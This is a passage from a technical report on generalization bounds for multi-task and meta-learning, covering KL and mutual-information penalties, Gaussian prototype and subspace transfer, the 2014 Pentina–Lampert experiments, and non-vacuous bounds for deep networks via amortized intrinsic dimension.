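A divergence can also be read as a message length. Suppose the clearance team wants to send 100 trained detectors, one per region, to headquarters, and both sides already know the hyperprior. As in the earlier example, there are 148 equally weighted candidate priors, each with 20 equally weighted predictors. The team first sends the number of the prior it chose, which takes about 5 nats, and then the number of a predictor for each region, which takes about 3 nats per region. The whole message takes about 305 nats, or 440 bits (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the team identified a prior separately for each region, the message would take about 800 nats.

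Gaussians need a different scheme, because an exact weight vector has infinitely many digits. The sender and receiver can share a long list of random draws from the reference distribution. The sender picks an entry that could pass as a draw from the learned posterior and sends the entry's position in the list. The expected length of that message is about the divergence of the posterior from the reference distribution, plus a small overhead. A broad posterior therefore needs only a short message, because many entries could pass as draws from it.

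Under this reading, $KL(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})$ is the length needed to describe what the regions have in common, and $KL(Q_i\,\|\,P)$ is the length needed to describe region *i*'s detector to someone who already has the common part. Moving what the detectors share into the prior shortens each region's own description, but if they share nothing, a common part only makes the message longer. The next section includes code lengths measured for deep networks.

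### What a nat costs

Every nat in a message adds the same amount to its length, but the 2014 bound weights shared nats much more heavily than private ones. A Gaussian example shows how much this matters.

An example is a set of tasks with linear detectors of ten weights each, as in the landmine tasks. The posterior for each task is a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, centred on that task's weight vector. The weight vectors each lie at distance 1 from their mean, which lies at distance 5 from zero.

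A learner that transfers nothing can use a fixed prior with variance 1, centred at zero. The average squared distance from zero to a task's weight vector is $25+1=26$, so the divergence term averages 13 nats per task.

A learner that transfers the centre places a Gaussian hyperposterior around it, again with variance 1. Any prior drawn from this hyperposterior has its own centre somewhere near the common one. The expected private cost falls to

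$$\tfrac12(1+10)=5.5\text{ nats per task}.$$

The 1 is the squared distance from the task to the common centre. The 10 comes from the spread of the hyperposterior, one unit for each direction, and it accounts for most of the cost. (The calculation assumes that a task's posterior is the same whichever prior the learner draws. A base learner whose posterior follows the prior part of the way would have a lower private cost.)

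The hyperprior is a Gaussian centred at zero with variance 10, so the shared cost is

$$\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{25}{10}+\tfrac{10}{10}-10+10\log 10\Big)=8.26\text{ nats}.$$

Sending the learned centre as part of the message shortens the total from the second task on. Two tasks take 19.3 nats with it and 26 without it. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* describes what a learned prior adds to the bound as "only one additional complexity term", which is accurate for guarantees on the observed tasks. Those bounds give shared and private nats the same coefficient, so the learned centre also reduces their total complexity from the second task on.

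Future tasks are another matter. With $m=100$, a private nat adds $1/(10n)$ to the 2014 bound, while a shared nat adds $1/\sqrt n+1/(10n)$. Both learners end up with the same task posteriors, so they have the same training loss, and the constants are the same too. The learned centre gives the lower bound when

$$8.26\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{10n}\Big)+0.55<1.30,$$

which first happens at 124 tasks. At that point one shared nat costs as much as 112 private ones.

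The best way to describe the common part therefore depends on who needs the guarantee. With 29 tasks of 100 examples each, the shortest message comes from a much narrower hyperposterior, with variance 0.034. The next table compares it with the other two choices, leaving out training loss and constants:

| Prior | Shared nats | Private nats per task | Whole message | Penalty, observed tasks | Penalty, future tasks |
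|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 0 | 13 | 377 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Learned, variance 1 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 168 | 0.58 | 2.11 |
| Learned, variance 0.034 | 24.6 | 0.67 | 44 | 0.15 | 4.73 |

The ranking for future tasks is the reverse of the ranking for observed tasks. A precise description of what 29 tasks have in common greatly reduces the divergence terms for those tasks, but the 2014 bound penalizes it heavily because it is based on only 29 sampled tasks.

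The threshold of 124 tasks depends strongly on how the proof sets its free parameter $\lambda$, so it should not be taken as a fact about the tasks themselves. Setting $\lambda=5\sqrt n$ instead of $\sqrt n$ at the environment level also improved the earlier worked example. Here, it makes each shared nat add about a fifth as much to the bound, and the threshold falls from 124 tasks to 7.

The number of tasks the learned centre needs to break even also depends on the amount of data per task. If the divergences stay the same, it needs about 15 tasks with 10 examples each, or about 1,200 tasks with 1,000 examples each. With more examples per task, each private nat adds less to the bound, so removing one helps less, while the amount a shared nat adds hardly changes. This matches the usual experience that transfer matters most when each task has little data, although the exact proportions come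 from the proof.

At the break-even point of 124 tasks, with $\delta=0.05$, both bounds are vacuous, at about 1.66 before adding any training loss. The fixed prior cannot give an informative guarantee because its bound never falls below 1.3, however many tasks there are. The learned centre makes one possible, but its penalties fall below 1 only at about 770 tasks, or at 53 with the better $\lambda$.

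### The same knowledge under different hyperpriors

The shared cost depends on the reference point as much as on what the system learned. In the next table the tasks, the hyperposterior and the predictors are all the same as before, and only the variance of the hyperprior changes:

| Hyperprior variance | Shared cost in nats | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 282 |
| 3.5 | 6.3 | 72 |
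| 10 | 8.3 | 124 |
| 100 | 18.2 | 594 |

Narrowing the hyperprior increases the part of the divergence that comes from the distance between its centre and the hyperposterior's, while broadening it increases the part that comes from the hyperposterior's precision. The best hyperprior variance for this centre is 3.5, but nobody could know that before learning the centre. If the hyperprior had happened to match the hyperposterior exactly, the shared divergence term would be zero, but performance on a new task would be the same.

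Pentina and Lampert, who use Gaussians of this form to transfer weight vectors, found that the choice also affects how quickly their method adapts. With a hyperprior variance of 1, it adapted very slowly and needed many tasks. With a variance of 10, it adapted faster and did as well as, or slightly better than, a method that averages earlier weight vectors. In their objective, the divergence for a centre at distance 5 is 12.5 nats under the narrower hyperprior and 1.25 under the broader one, apart from a constant that does not affect where the centre is placed.

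They suggest choosing the hyperprior by model selection. If the selection uses the observed tasks, the theorem no longer applies directly, because it needs a hyperprior fixed in advance. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates fixes this, and loosens the bound only slightly when there are few. With ten candidate variances, it adds $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to the $\log(2/\delta)$ in the constants.

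### From divergence to mutual information

A related line of work does away with the chosen reference. It uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. It is the divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$I(X;Y)=KL(P_{X,Y}\,\|\,P_XP_Y).$$

Let *U* be the common knowledge that the system passes on, such as a prior drawn from the hyperposterior, let $W_i$ be the predictor for task *i*, and let $\mathbf{S}$ be all *n* training sets together. Chen, Shui and Marchand (2021), in *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning*, split the information that all of these carry about the training sets in the same way as the chain rule splits the divergence:

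$$I(U,W_1,\dots,W_n;\mathbf{S})\le I(U;\mathbf{S})+\sum_{i=1}^n I(W_i;S_i\,|\,U).$$

The sum again has one shared part and one private part per task. (They print an equality. In general it is an inequality, because training sets that were independent can become dependent once *U* is known, but the inequality goes the way their argument needs.)

They also prove the identity that connects mutual information to PAC-Bayes. Let $\overline{\mathcal{Q}}$ be the average hyperposterior over all the collections of tasks that the system might have observed. Writing $\log(\mathcal{Q}/\mathcal{P})$ as $\log(\mathcal{Q}/\overline{\mathcal{Q}})+\log(\overline{\mathcal{Q}}/\mathcal{P})$ and averaging gives

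$$\mathbf{E}_{\mathbf{S}}\,KL(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})=I(U;\mathbf{S})+KL(\overline{\mathcal{Q}}\,\|\,\mathcal{P}).$$

On average, the shared divergence term comes from how much the transferred knowledge depends on which tasks the system saw, and from how badly the hyperprior fits the environment. The best possible hyperprior is $\overline{\mathcal{Q}}$, which leaves only the first source, the mutual information.

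In the Gaussian example the two sources are wildly unequal. Suppose the tasks scatter around the centre in a Gaussian cloud and the learner centres its hyperposterior on the average of 29 observed weight vectors. The mutual information is then

$$5\log\Big(1+\frac{0.1}{29}\Big)\approx 0.017\text{ nats}.$$

Almost all of the 8.26 nats are mismatch. They provide information about the environment to someone who did not know where the centre was. But any other 29 tasks would have led to nearly the same centre, so the result contains almost no information about the particular tasks used. Narrowing the hyperposterior to variance 0.034 raises the mutual information to about 0.5 nats, because a less noisy draw reveals more about those tasks.

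High mutual information therefore means that the common knowledge contains chance features of the sample, which will not help with the next task.

### A bound in expectation

Mutual information yields a guarantee in much the same way as divergence does. Jose and Simeone proved an early bound of this kind in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* (2020). For learners that keep separate training and test data within each task, it bounds the average gap in terms of the mutual information between *U* and the data of all observed tasks.

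Plain mutual information is infinite when a deterministic algorithm outputs exact real numbers, since the output can then identify the training data completely. *Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) avoids this with a hypothetical setup of $2n$ tasks arranged in *n* pairs. A fair coin flip determines which task of each pair the system observes, and *T* denotes the *n* results. Each task has $2m$ examples, also in pairs, and further coin flips *C* determine which example of each pair goes into the training set. *Z* denotes all the data, used and unused.

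One of their bounds, which recovers an earlier result of Rezazadeh and colleagues, is

$$\Big|\mathbf{E}\big[\mathrm{er}-\widehat{\mathrm{er}}\big]\Big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(U;T\,|\,Z,C)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W';C'\,|\,Z,T)}{m}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{er}$ is the transfer risk and $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}$ is the empirical multi-task risk. $W'$ is the predictor that the base learner returns on a task outside the observed set, and $C'$ are the coin flips that determined its training examples.

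The environment term measures how well someone who has *U* and all the data could guess which tasks the system observed. The term is zero if *U* doesn't help with the guess. If every coin can be recovered from *U*, the information is $n\log 2$ and the term is 1.18, which is vacuous but finite. The task term does the same for the training examples of a new task. It concerns a new task because Hellström and Durisi use the training loss on new tasks as the intermediate step between observed and future tasks, whereas Pentina and Lampert use the loss on fresh data from the observed tasks.

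Suppose that *U* contains 5 nats of information about 100 tasks and $W'$ contains 3 nats about its 100 training examples. The bound on the gap is then $0.32+0.24=0.56$. With the same amount of data and divergences of 5 and 3 nats, the penalties in the 2014 bound total 1.20. The two bounds measure different quantities in nats, so the comparison isn't like for like, but it shows how much the square root and the absence of $\delta$ lower the bound.

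### A rate that is too good

Some bounds have a far smaller environment term. Chen and colleagues divide the shared and private information together by $nm$ under one square root, and note that their bound goes to zero when $n$ stays fixed and $m$ grows. This result contradicts the argument that extra examples from known tasks give no information about which tasks will come next.

A small example confirms the contradiction. Suppose the environment contains two equally common types of region. Detector *a* is always right in the first type and always wrong in the second, and detector *b* is the reverse. A system surveys one region, keeps the detector that works there, and uses it unchanged in the next region. Its training loss is 0, but its expected loss on the next region is 0.5, however many readings it took. The common knowledge is one of two detectors, so it carries at most $\log 2$ nats.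 With 100 readings, the formula limits the gap to 0.06, but the true gap is 0.5.

The error is to treat the *m* readings from a region as *m* separate draws from the environment. A corollary in Hellström and Durisi makes a similar mistake, although the bound stated above does not. Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization*, criticize earlier bounds of both kinds for unrealistic independence assumptions, but their overview still lists $1/\sqrt{nm}$ as the rate of several results, including their own. The two-type environment rules out that rate for any bound in which the information stays limited as *m* grows.

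### Averages over collections and guarantees for one

The mutual-information bound limits the gap between training loss and expected loss, averaged over all the collections of tasks and data that the system might have received, but the team has only one collection. If the training loss were 0.4 too low in half of all possible collections and 0.4 too high in the other half, the average gap would be zero, and the bound could be zero too.

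Markov's inequality turns a bound on the average over collections into a weak high-probability bound for a single collection. For example, if the transfer risk averages at most 0.1 over collections, then it is at most 2 with probability at least 0.95. PAC-Bayesian bounds give a high-probability statement directly, but add a $\log(1/\delta)$ term to the numerator.

The other difference is that one can calculate $KL(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})$ from the hyperposterior, the hyperprior and the observed data, whereas the mutual information depends on what the system would have learned from every other collection, and hence on the unknown environment. Zakerinia and colleagues make the same comparison and note that information-theoretic bounds usually hold in expectation, are harder to compute, and rely on priors that depend on the unknown distribution. The identity above shows that the divergence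 from a hyperprior is, on average, at least as large as the mutual information. One can therefore use that divergence instead, but this brings back the PAC-Bayesian penalty and its mismatch.

The two approaches are connected. Hellström and Durisi also prove a high-probability version of their bound, up to unspecified constants. Its penalties are divergences for the actual draw of the data, and averaging them over all draws gives conditional mutual informations.

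### How far the bound measures quality

Pentina and Lampert use "quality" to describe the whole bound, including the training loss. This is fairer than using it to describe only the divergences, which can be very misleading on their own.

Moving the learned centre in the Gaussian example to the opposite side of zero leaves the shared term at 8.26 nats, because the centre is just as far from the hyperprior. The private term rises from 5.5 to 55.5 nats per task, because the centre no longer suits the tasks. The shared term therefore measures how far the learner moved the centre, and only the private terms and the training loss show whether the direction was good.

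The private divergence is also zero when a base learner ignores its data and returns the prior, but the resulting detectors may be useless. Low divergences are therefore a good sign only when the training loss is also low.

The full bound is a sensible way to choose between hyperposteriors, given a fixed hyperprior and the observed tasks, but it cannot prove that transfer helped. In the Gaussian example with unlimited tasks, the penalties are 0.56 with the learned centre and 1.31 without it. These penalties are part of upper bounds on the loss, so the learner that starts from scratch could still have a lower loss than the learner with transfer. Showing a gain would require a lower bound on the loss from scratch or a test on new tasks.

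Chen and colleagues argue that common knowledge helps. Under an assumption about how *U*, *W* and the data depend on one another, they show that a predictor carries no more information about its training set once *U* is known, so that $I(W;S\,|\,U)\le I(W;S)$. A smaller information term gives a smaller bound. For a new task, however, *U* is independent of the training set, and a lemma in Hellström and Durisi then gives the opposite inequality, so conditioning on *U* can at best leave the information term unchanged.

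A smaller bound does not rule out *negative transfer* either, in which prior knowledge worsens performance on a new task. Suppose nine tenths of the tasks lie around the centre, as before, and the remaining tenth lie around the opposite point. With the learned centre, the task-specific divergence is 5.5 nats for the majority and 55.5 for the minority, an average of 10.5. This average is still below the fixed prior's 13 nats, so with more than about 1,100 tasks the 2014 bound is smaller for the learned centre.

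Replacing the fixed prior with the transferred one raises the penalty for a minority task from 0.34 to 0.57 and lowers the penalty for a majority task from 0.34 to 0.28, under McAllester's bound with 100 examples and $\delta=0.05$. Whether the actual loss on minority tasks also rises depends on how closely the base learner keeps to its prior when data are scarce.

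## How shared parameters and representations enter the bound

The 2014 theorem holds for any family of priors and any deterministic base learner, so getting an algorithm from it requires choosing both. Pentina and Lampert work through two choices for linear predictors. In parameter transfer, the tasks share a typical weight vector. In representation transfer, the weight vectors can differ a lot but all lie in one low-dimensional subspace.

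### A shared weight vector

Landmine detectors for different regions probably weight the nine radar features in similar ways. Parameter transfer assumes one unknown *prototype* weight vector, with a small variation for each task. The prior is a Gaussian around a candidate prototype $w_P$, with variance 1 in every direction. The base learner is ridge regression centred on the same vector, which finds the *w* that minimizes

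$$\|w-w_P\|^2+\frac{C}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(y_j-\langle w,x_j\rangle\big)^2.$$

The number *C* sets how much the data count against the prototype. The posterior is a Gaussian of variance 1 around the solution $w_Q$. Let *X* be the matrix with the inputs as columns and *Y* the vector of labels. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$w_Q=A\,w_P+b,\qquad A=\Big(I+\frac Cm XX^\top\Big)^{-1},\qquad b=\frac Cm\,A\,XY.$$

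This is easier to read in terms of $\hat w$, the ordinary least-squares solution for the task. If $XX^\top$ is invertible, then $b=(I-A)\hat w$, and

$$w_Q=A\,w_P+(I-A)\,\hat w.$$

The base learner therefore returns a weighted average of the prototype and the least-squares solution. When *C* is small, *A* is close to the identity and the average stays near the prototype. Increasing *C* moves it toward the least-squares solution, especially in directions where the inputs vary a lot.

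At the upper level, the hyperprior is a Gaussian over prototypes with centre zero and variance $\sigma$. The hyperposterior is a Gaussian with variance 1 around a vector $w_{\mathcal Q}$, which is all that the system has to learn. The shared divergence is $\|w_{\mathcal Q}\|^2/2\sigma$ plus a constant. For a given prototype, the private divergence of task *i* is half the squared distance from $w_P$ to $w_Q$, and averaging it over the hyperposterior gives

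$$\tfrac12\big\|(I-A_i)(\hat w_i-w_{\mathcal Q})\big\|^2+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\,(I-A_i)^2.$$

In the Gaussian example of the previous section, the task posteriors did not depend on the prior draw, and each task's KL term was 5.5 nats. A base learner that moves only halfway from the prototype to the same solutions ($A=\tfrac12 I$) reduces this term to a quarter, about 1.4 nats, but its training loss will usually be higher.

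Substituting both divergences into the theorem gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{er}(w_{\mathcal Q})\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(w_{\mathcal Q})&+\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{n\sqrt{\bar m}}\Big)\frac{\|w_{\mathcal Q}\|^2}{2\sigma}\\&+\frac1{2n\sqrt{\bar m}}\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|(I-A_i)(\hat w_i-w_{\mathcal Q})\big\|^2+\mathrm{const}.\end{aligned}$$

Pentina and Lampert minimize the right-hand side with an algorithm they call PL-G, for prior learning with a Gaussian hyperprior. The training loss and the last sum are smaller when the prototype is close to the solutions of the observed tasks, and the term with $\sigma$ is smaller when the prototype is close to zero.

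For squared loss, the best $w_{\mathcal Q}$ has a closed form. It is especially simple if $C=1$ and every task's inputs satisfy $XX^\top/m=I$, so that $A=\tfrac12I$ throughout. The learned prototype is then the plain average of the least-squares solutions, multiplied by

$$\frac{D}{D+R},\qquad D=\frac14+\frac1{8\sqrt{\bar m}},\qquad R=\frac1{2\sigma}\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{n\sqrt{\bar m}}\Big).$$

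With 100 examples per task, the factor takes these values:

| Observed tasks | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

An older method, adaptive ridge regression (ARR), centres its regularizer on the plain average of the earlier tasks' weight vectors. In this simple case, PL-G differs from ARR mainly by a shrinkage toward zero that weakens as tasks accumulate. The table also shows why PL-G adapted so slowly with $\sigma=1$ in the experiments.

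### The factor of two for a fixed predictor

The theorem covers a Gibbs predictor that draws a prototype from the hyperposterior and then a weight vector from the posterior. For an input *x* from task *i*, its score is normally distributed with mean $\langle\bar w_i,x\rangle$, where $\bar w_i=A_iw_{\mathcal Q}+b_i$, and variance $x^\top(I+A_iA_i^\top)x$, with one term from each draw. The probability that the predictor misclassifies a training point is therefore an explicit normal tail probability, which can be minimized numerically.

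The clearance team would rather use the fixed detector $\bar w_i$. Because the posterior is symmetric, this detector gives the same answers as the majority vote, so its error is at most twice the random detector's. The factor of two also holds for regression with a squared loss capped at 1, because at least half of the random predictions are at least as far from the true value as the central prediction.

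For twenty landmine regions and $\delta=0.05$, doubling raises the constants in the environment term from 0.85 to 1.7. For regression, Pentina and Lampert replace the capped training loss with the ordinary squared loss to get a tractable objective. For a random predictor, that loss includes the variance $x^\top(I+A_iA_i^\top)x$, which is at least 1 if the inputs include a constant feature equal to 1. The variance does not depend on $w_{\mathcal Q}$, so it does not affect which prototype the algorithm chooses, but it makes the resulting guarantee vacuous for any number of tasks and examples.

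### A shared subspace

Tasks can need very different weight vectors but still depend on the same few combinations of features. In the previous section's example, a tenth of the tasks lay around the point opposite the common centre, and the learned centre suited them poorly. A line through zero and the centre also passes through the opposite point, so a prior along that line can suit both groups.

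Pentina and Lampert represent a *k*-dimensional subspace by a $d\times k$ matrix *B* with orthonormal columns. The base learner replaces each input *x* with its *k* coordinates $B^\top x$ and runs ridge regression on those, which gives a short weight vector $w_i(B)$ for task *i*. The prior is a Gaussian inside the subspace with centre zero and variance $\sigma$, and the posterior has the same variance and centre $w_i(B)$. The private divergence is then

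$$KL(Q_i\,\|\,P)=\frac{\|w_i(B)\|^2}{2\sigma}.$$

In the two-group example, each group lies a distance of 5 from zero along the line, so with $\sigma=10$ a typical task from either group has a KL term of 1.25 nats.

The hyperprior makes all matrices *B* equally likely. The hyperposterior has a density proportional to $\exp(\mathrm{tr}(M^\top B))$, which peaks at a matrix *M* that the system learns. By symmetry, the shared divergence is the same for every *M*, so it drops out of the optimization. What remains is

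$$\mathrm{er}(M)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf E_{B}\Big[\widehat{\mathrm{er}}\big(w_i(B)\big)+\frac{\|w_i(B)\|^2}{2\sigma\sqrt{\bar m}}\Big]+\mathrm{const},$$

where *B* is drawn from the hyperposterior. A subspace scores well if it and its neighbours allow a small training loss with small weights. The condition on weights counts against directions in which the inputs hardly vary. If a feature's spread halves, the weight on it has to double to have the same effect, and the penalty becomes four times as large.

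The algorithm, PL-L (for a Langevin hyperprior), departs from this formula because the average over *B* is hard to compute. Pentina and Lampert replace the average with the value at *M*, and each random predictor with the central one. This matters because their hyperposterior is extremely broad. In ten dimensions, the dimension of the landmine data, the squared cosine of the angle between *M* and a line drawn from the hyperposterior averages 0.107, against 0.100 for a line drawn uniformly at random. The theorem therefore covers a learner that uses an almost random line, whereas PL-L uses *M*.

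A sharper peak would bring the two closer but increase the bound. For an average squared cosine of 0.9, the same family of distributions needs a shared divergence of about 11 nats, which with twenty tasks adds 2.4 to the 2014 bound. PL-L is a sensible algorithm based on the theorem, but the theorem gives no guarantee for its output.

### The experiments of 2014

Pentina and Lampert tested the algorithms on three public datasets, two of which this report has not yet described. The School data contain exam scores of 15,362 London students, and each of the 139 schools is a task. The Animals data contain photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Each task is to distinguish collies from one other kind of animal, with about 20 images of each, and no image appears in more than one task.

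| Dataset | Tasks | Held out as future tasks | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | 29 | 9 | area under the ROC curve |
| School | 139 | 39 | mean squared error |
| Animals | 49 | 9 | share of wrong answers |

They followed the landmine procedure on all three datasets, with 100 repetitions each. The baselines were ridge regression without transfer, ARR, and ELLA, which learns a shared subspace with sparse task weights. For all methods except ELLA and plain ridge regression, they chose *C* by a form of cross-validation that imitates transfer. They used one third of each task's data to learn the prior, another third to train predictors with it, and the last third to test those predictors.

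With enough observed tasks, both new algorithms beat ridge regression without transfer. PL-G matched ARR when $\sigma=10$, and PL-L was comparable to ELLA. On the landmine data, PL-L's performance hardly depended on *k* or $\sigma$. On the School data, it nearly matched ELLA's improvement with $\sigma=10$ but fell short with $\sigma=1$. The Animals data were too large for the subspace methods, so Pentina and Lampert did not run those methods on them.

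These results showed that minimizing a bound could perform as well as hand-designed methods. The paper reports prediction performance but no values of the bound, so the results don't test the guarantee. Choosing *C* using the observed tasks also breaks the theorem's assumption of a fixed base learner, and requires the same correction to $\delta$ as choosing the hyperprior variance.

### When a prototype or a subspace pays off

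Later theory for linear models gives a clearer account of when each kind of sharing helps. Denevi, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization*, study a base learner that takes small gradient steps and regularizes toward a fixed vector *h*. They compare its transfer risk with the average loss of the best linear predictor for each task. If inputs have length at most *R* and the slope of the loss is at most *L*, the excess is at most

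$$2RL\,V_h\sqrt{\frac{2(\log m+1)}{m}},\qquad V_h^2=\tfrac12\,\mathbf E_t\|w_t-h\|^2,$$

where $w_t$ is the best weight vector for task *t*, and the strength of the regularization suits $V_h$.

The best *h* for this bound is the mean of the task vectors. In the Gaussian example, the mean is at distance 5 from zero and the tasks are at distance 1 from the mean, so $V_h^2$ is 0.5 for the mean and 13 for zero. Centring on the mean therefore makes the bound about five times smaller. Ignoring the logarithm, a learner centred on zero would need 26 times as many examples per task to get the same bound. This advantage disappears if the task vectors scatter about as widely around their mean as around zero. Denevi and colleagues also give a method that updates *h* as tasks arrive, with a guarantee on its transfer risk.

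For subspaces, the difficulty is usually a direction that few tasks use. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, determine how accurately any method can recover a shared subspace from *n* linear regression tasks with *m* examples each. Up to constants, and under conditions on the inputs, the best achievable error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda\,nm}}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda^2\,nm^2}},$$

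where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the tasks together express the subspace's weakest direction. (It is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the average of $w_iw_i^\top$.) A new task inside the true subspace then has an excess squared loss of order *k/m* plus the square of this error, instead of the usual *d/m*.

In one of their examples, all tasks but one have the same weight vector, and the last has a vector at right angles to it. Then $\lambda=1/n$. As long as there are no more tasks than examples per task, the error is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, which is about what the last task's own data would give. The other tasks don't help find the rare direction. PL-L's objective averages over tasks, so a subspace that misses this direction also worsens the objective very little.

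*Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) shows that, for a fixed accuracy in noisy linear regression, the total number of examples required grows like $kn+dk^3$, or $k+dk^3/n$ per task. This has the same form as Baxter's $k+W/n$ for neural-network features. In both, the first term covers the examples each task needs to fit its own $k$ weights, and the second is its share of the examples needed to learn the common representation.

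### Deep networks and amortized intrinsic dimension

Applying the Gaussian construction directly to deep networks gives a vacuous bound. For example, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits has 21,840 weights. If the hyperposterior has variance 1 in every direction and the task posteriors do not follow the prior draw, the spread alone contributes 10,920 nats per task. With 2,000 examples per task, that adds 244 to the 2014 bound. Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025) write in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* that, for this reason, earlier bounds were vacuous by several orders of magnitude when they could be computed at all.

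Their remedy is to train far fewer numbers than the network has weights. They build on a construction that Li and colleagues introduced in 2018 for a single task. It starts from a random weight vector $\theta_0$ and sets

$$\theta=\theta_0+Rw,$$

where *R* is a fixed random matrix and training adjusts only the short vector *w*. The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the smallest length of *w* that reaches 90% of the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network.

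For several tasks, Zakerinia and colleagues learn the directions as well:

$$\theta_i=\theta_0+B\alpha_i,\qquad B=[R_1v_1,\dots,R_kv_k].$$

Here the matrices $R_j$ are random and fixed, the vectors $v_j$ contain *l* numbers each and are common to all tasks, and $\alpha_i$ contains the *k* coefficients of task *i*. This is representation transfer again, with a subspace of network weights in place of a subspace of features. Training adjusts $lk$ shared numbers and $nk$ private ones. The *amortized intrinsic dimension* is the smallest value of

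$$\frac{lk}{n}+k$$

that reaches 90% of the average accuracy of networks trained separately.

If all the tasks are identical and each has intrinsic dimension *D*, one direction is enough, and the amortized dimension is $D/n+1$. If the tasks have nothing in common, each needs its own direction, and the amortized dimension is $D+n$, which is worse than training separately.

In an example with MNIST digits, each of 30 tasks has 2,000 images with 200 pixels shuffled, using one shuffle per task. Networks trained separately need 400 dimensions each, or 12,000 numbers in total. With a shared basis, $l=65$ and $k=10$ suffice, so the 30 networks together need $65\cdot 10+30\cdot 10=950$ numbers, about 32 per task.

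Sharing helped less when the tasks permuted the digit labels instead, reducing the requirement only from 300 to 167 numbers per task, with $k=50$. Any 30 weight vectors fit in a subspace of 30 dimensions, so a basis of 50 directions for 30 tasks is no evidence of a common low-dimensional subspace. The saving comes from how compactly the shared numbers describe the directions. All these figures are upper limits, since a different way of sharing might need fewer numbers.

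### From code length to a guarantee

Fewer trainable numbers mean a shorter description of the networks, and the description length gives a bound. Let $L(E)$ be the number of bits needed to write down the shared part *E*, and $L_E(f_1,\dots,f_n)$ the number needed for all the task predictors once *E* is known. Zakerinia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every choice of *E* and of predictors satisfies

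$$\widetilde{\mathrm{er}}(f_1,\dots,f_n)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(f_1,\dots,f_n)+\sqrt{\frac{\big(L(E)+L_E(f_1,\dots,f_n)\big)\log2+\log\frac1\delta}{2mn}}.$$

The proof extends the counting argument for *M* detectors. By Hoeffding's inequality, for one fixed choice of *E* and predictors, the probability that the true loss exceeds the training loss by *t* or more is at most $e^{-2t^2mn}$. Zakerinia and colleagues assign the share $\delta\,2^{-L}$ to each choice whose description takes *L* bits, rather than dividing $\delta$ equally among all choices. These shares add up to at most $\delta$ if no codeword is a prefix of another. Setting the Hoeffding bound equal to the share and solving for *t* gives the theorem.

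The two lengths correspond to the shared and private parts of the chain rule. A code amounts to a prior that gives an object with code length $L$ a weight of $2^{-L}$, and if the posterior puts all its weight on that object, the divergence is $L\log2$. Lampert (2025) points out in *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning* that the shared part can be a prototype, with a code for each task's difference from it, or a subspace, with a code for each task's coordinates. These two choices are counterparts of the two instances from 2014.

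To keep the codes short, Zakerinia and colleagues round the trained numbers to a few values listed in a codebook, fine-tune the rounded networks, and compress the result. The random matrices need no bits because they are fixed before training. For the shuffled-pixel tasks they obtained:

| | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.234 | 0.101 |
| Description length per task | 855 bits | 94 bits |
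| Guaranteed error at most | 0.612 | 0.196 |

The joint description has 2,323 shared bits and 508 bits for the coefficients of all 30 tasks. With $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.128 and the guarantee is 0.23. The value 0.196 comes from a companion fast-rate theorem, which is tighter when the training error is small. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* covers training sets of unequal size, which complicate the fast-rate form. About a third of the improvement over separate training comes from the lower training error and the rest from the shorter code.

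The same pattern holds for the other tasks. Folktables tasks predict from census data whether a person's income exceeds a threshold, with one task per region. Product tasks classify reviews as positive or negative, with one task per product. The CIFAR tasks use small photographs from 3 classes (CIFAR-10) or 10 classes (CIFAR-100), and have results for both a convolutional network and a transformer.

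| Tasks | Dimension alone | Amortized dimension | Guarantee alone | Joint guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 400 | 32 | 0.612 | 0.196 |
| MNIST, permuted labels | 300 | 167 | 0.576 | 0.350 |
| Folktables | 50 | 10 | 0.566 | 0.388 |
| Products | 50 | 10 | 0.332 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 200 | 12 | 0.874 | 0.527 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 200 | 27 | 0.660 | 0.280 |
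| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 1,500 | 36 | 0.994 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | 550 | 100 | 0.905 | 0.658 |

These are the first non-vacuous guarantees for deep multi-task learning, though some are weak. The convolutional network's error bound on CIFAR-100 is 0.830, not far below the 0.9 error of random guessing with ten balanced classes. The transformers also had an advantage because they were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

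Part of the gain comes from encoding the task-specific parts together. In one Folktables example, the coefficients of 60 networks took 1,124 bits in a joint code and 2,591 bits in separate codes, because in the joint code all the tasks shared one codebook and one frequency table. The 2014 bound adds up a separate divergence for each task, so it can benefit from regularities shared across tasks only if the learner builds them into the prior.

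### What the guarantees cover

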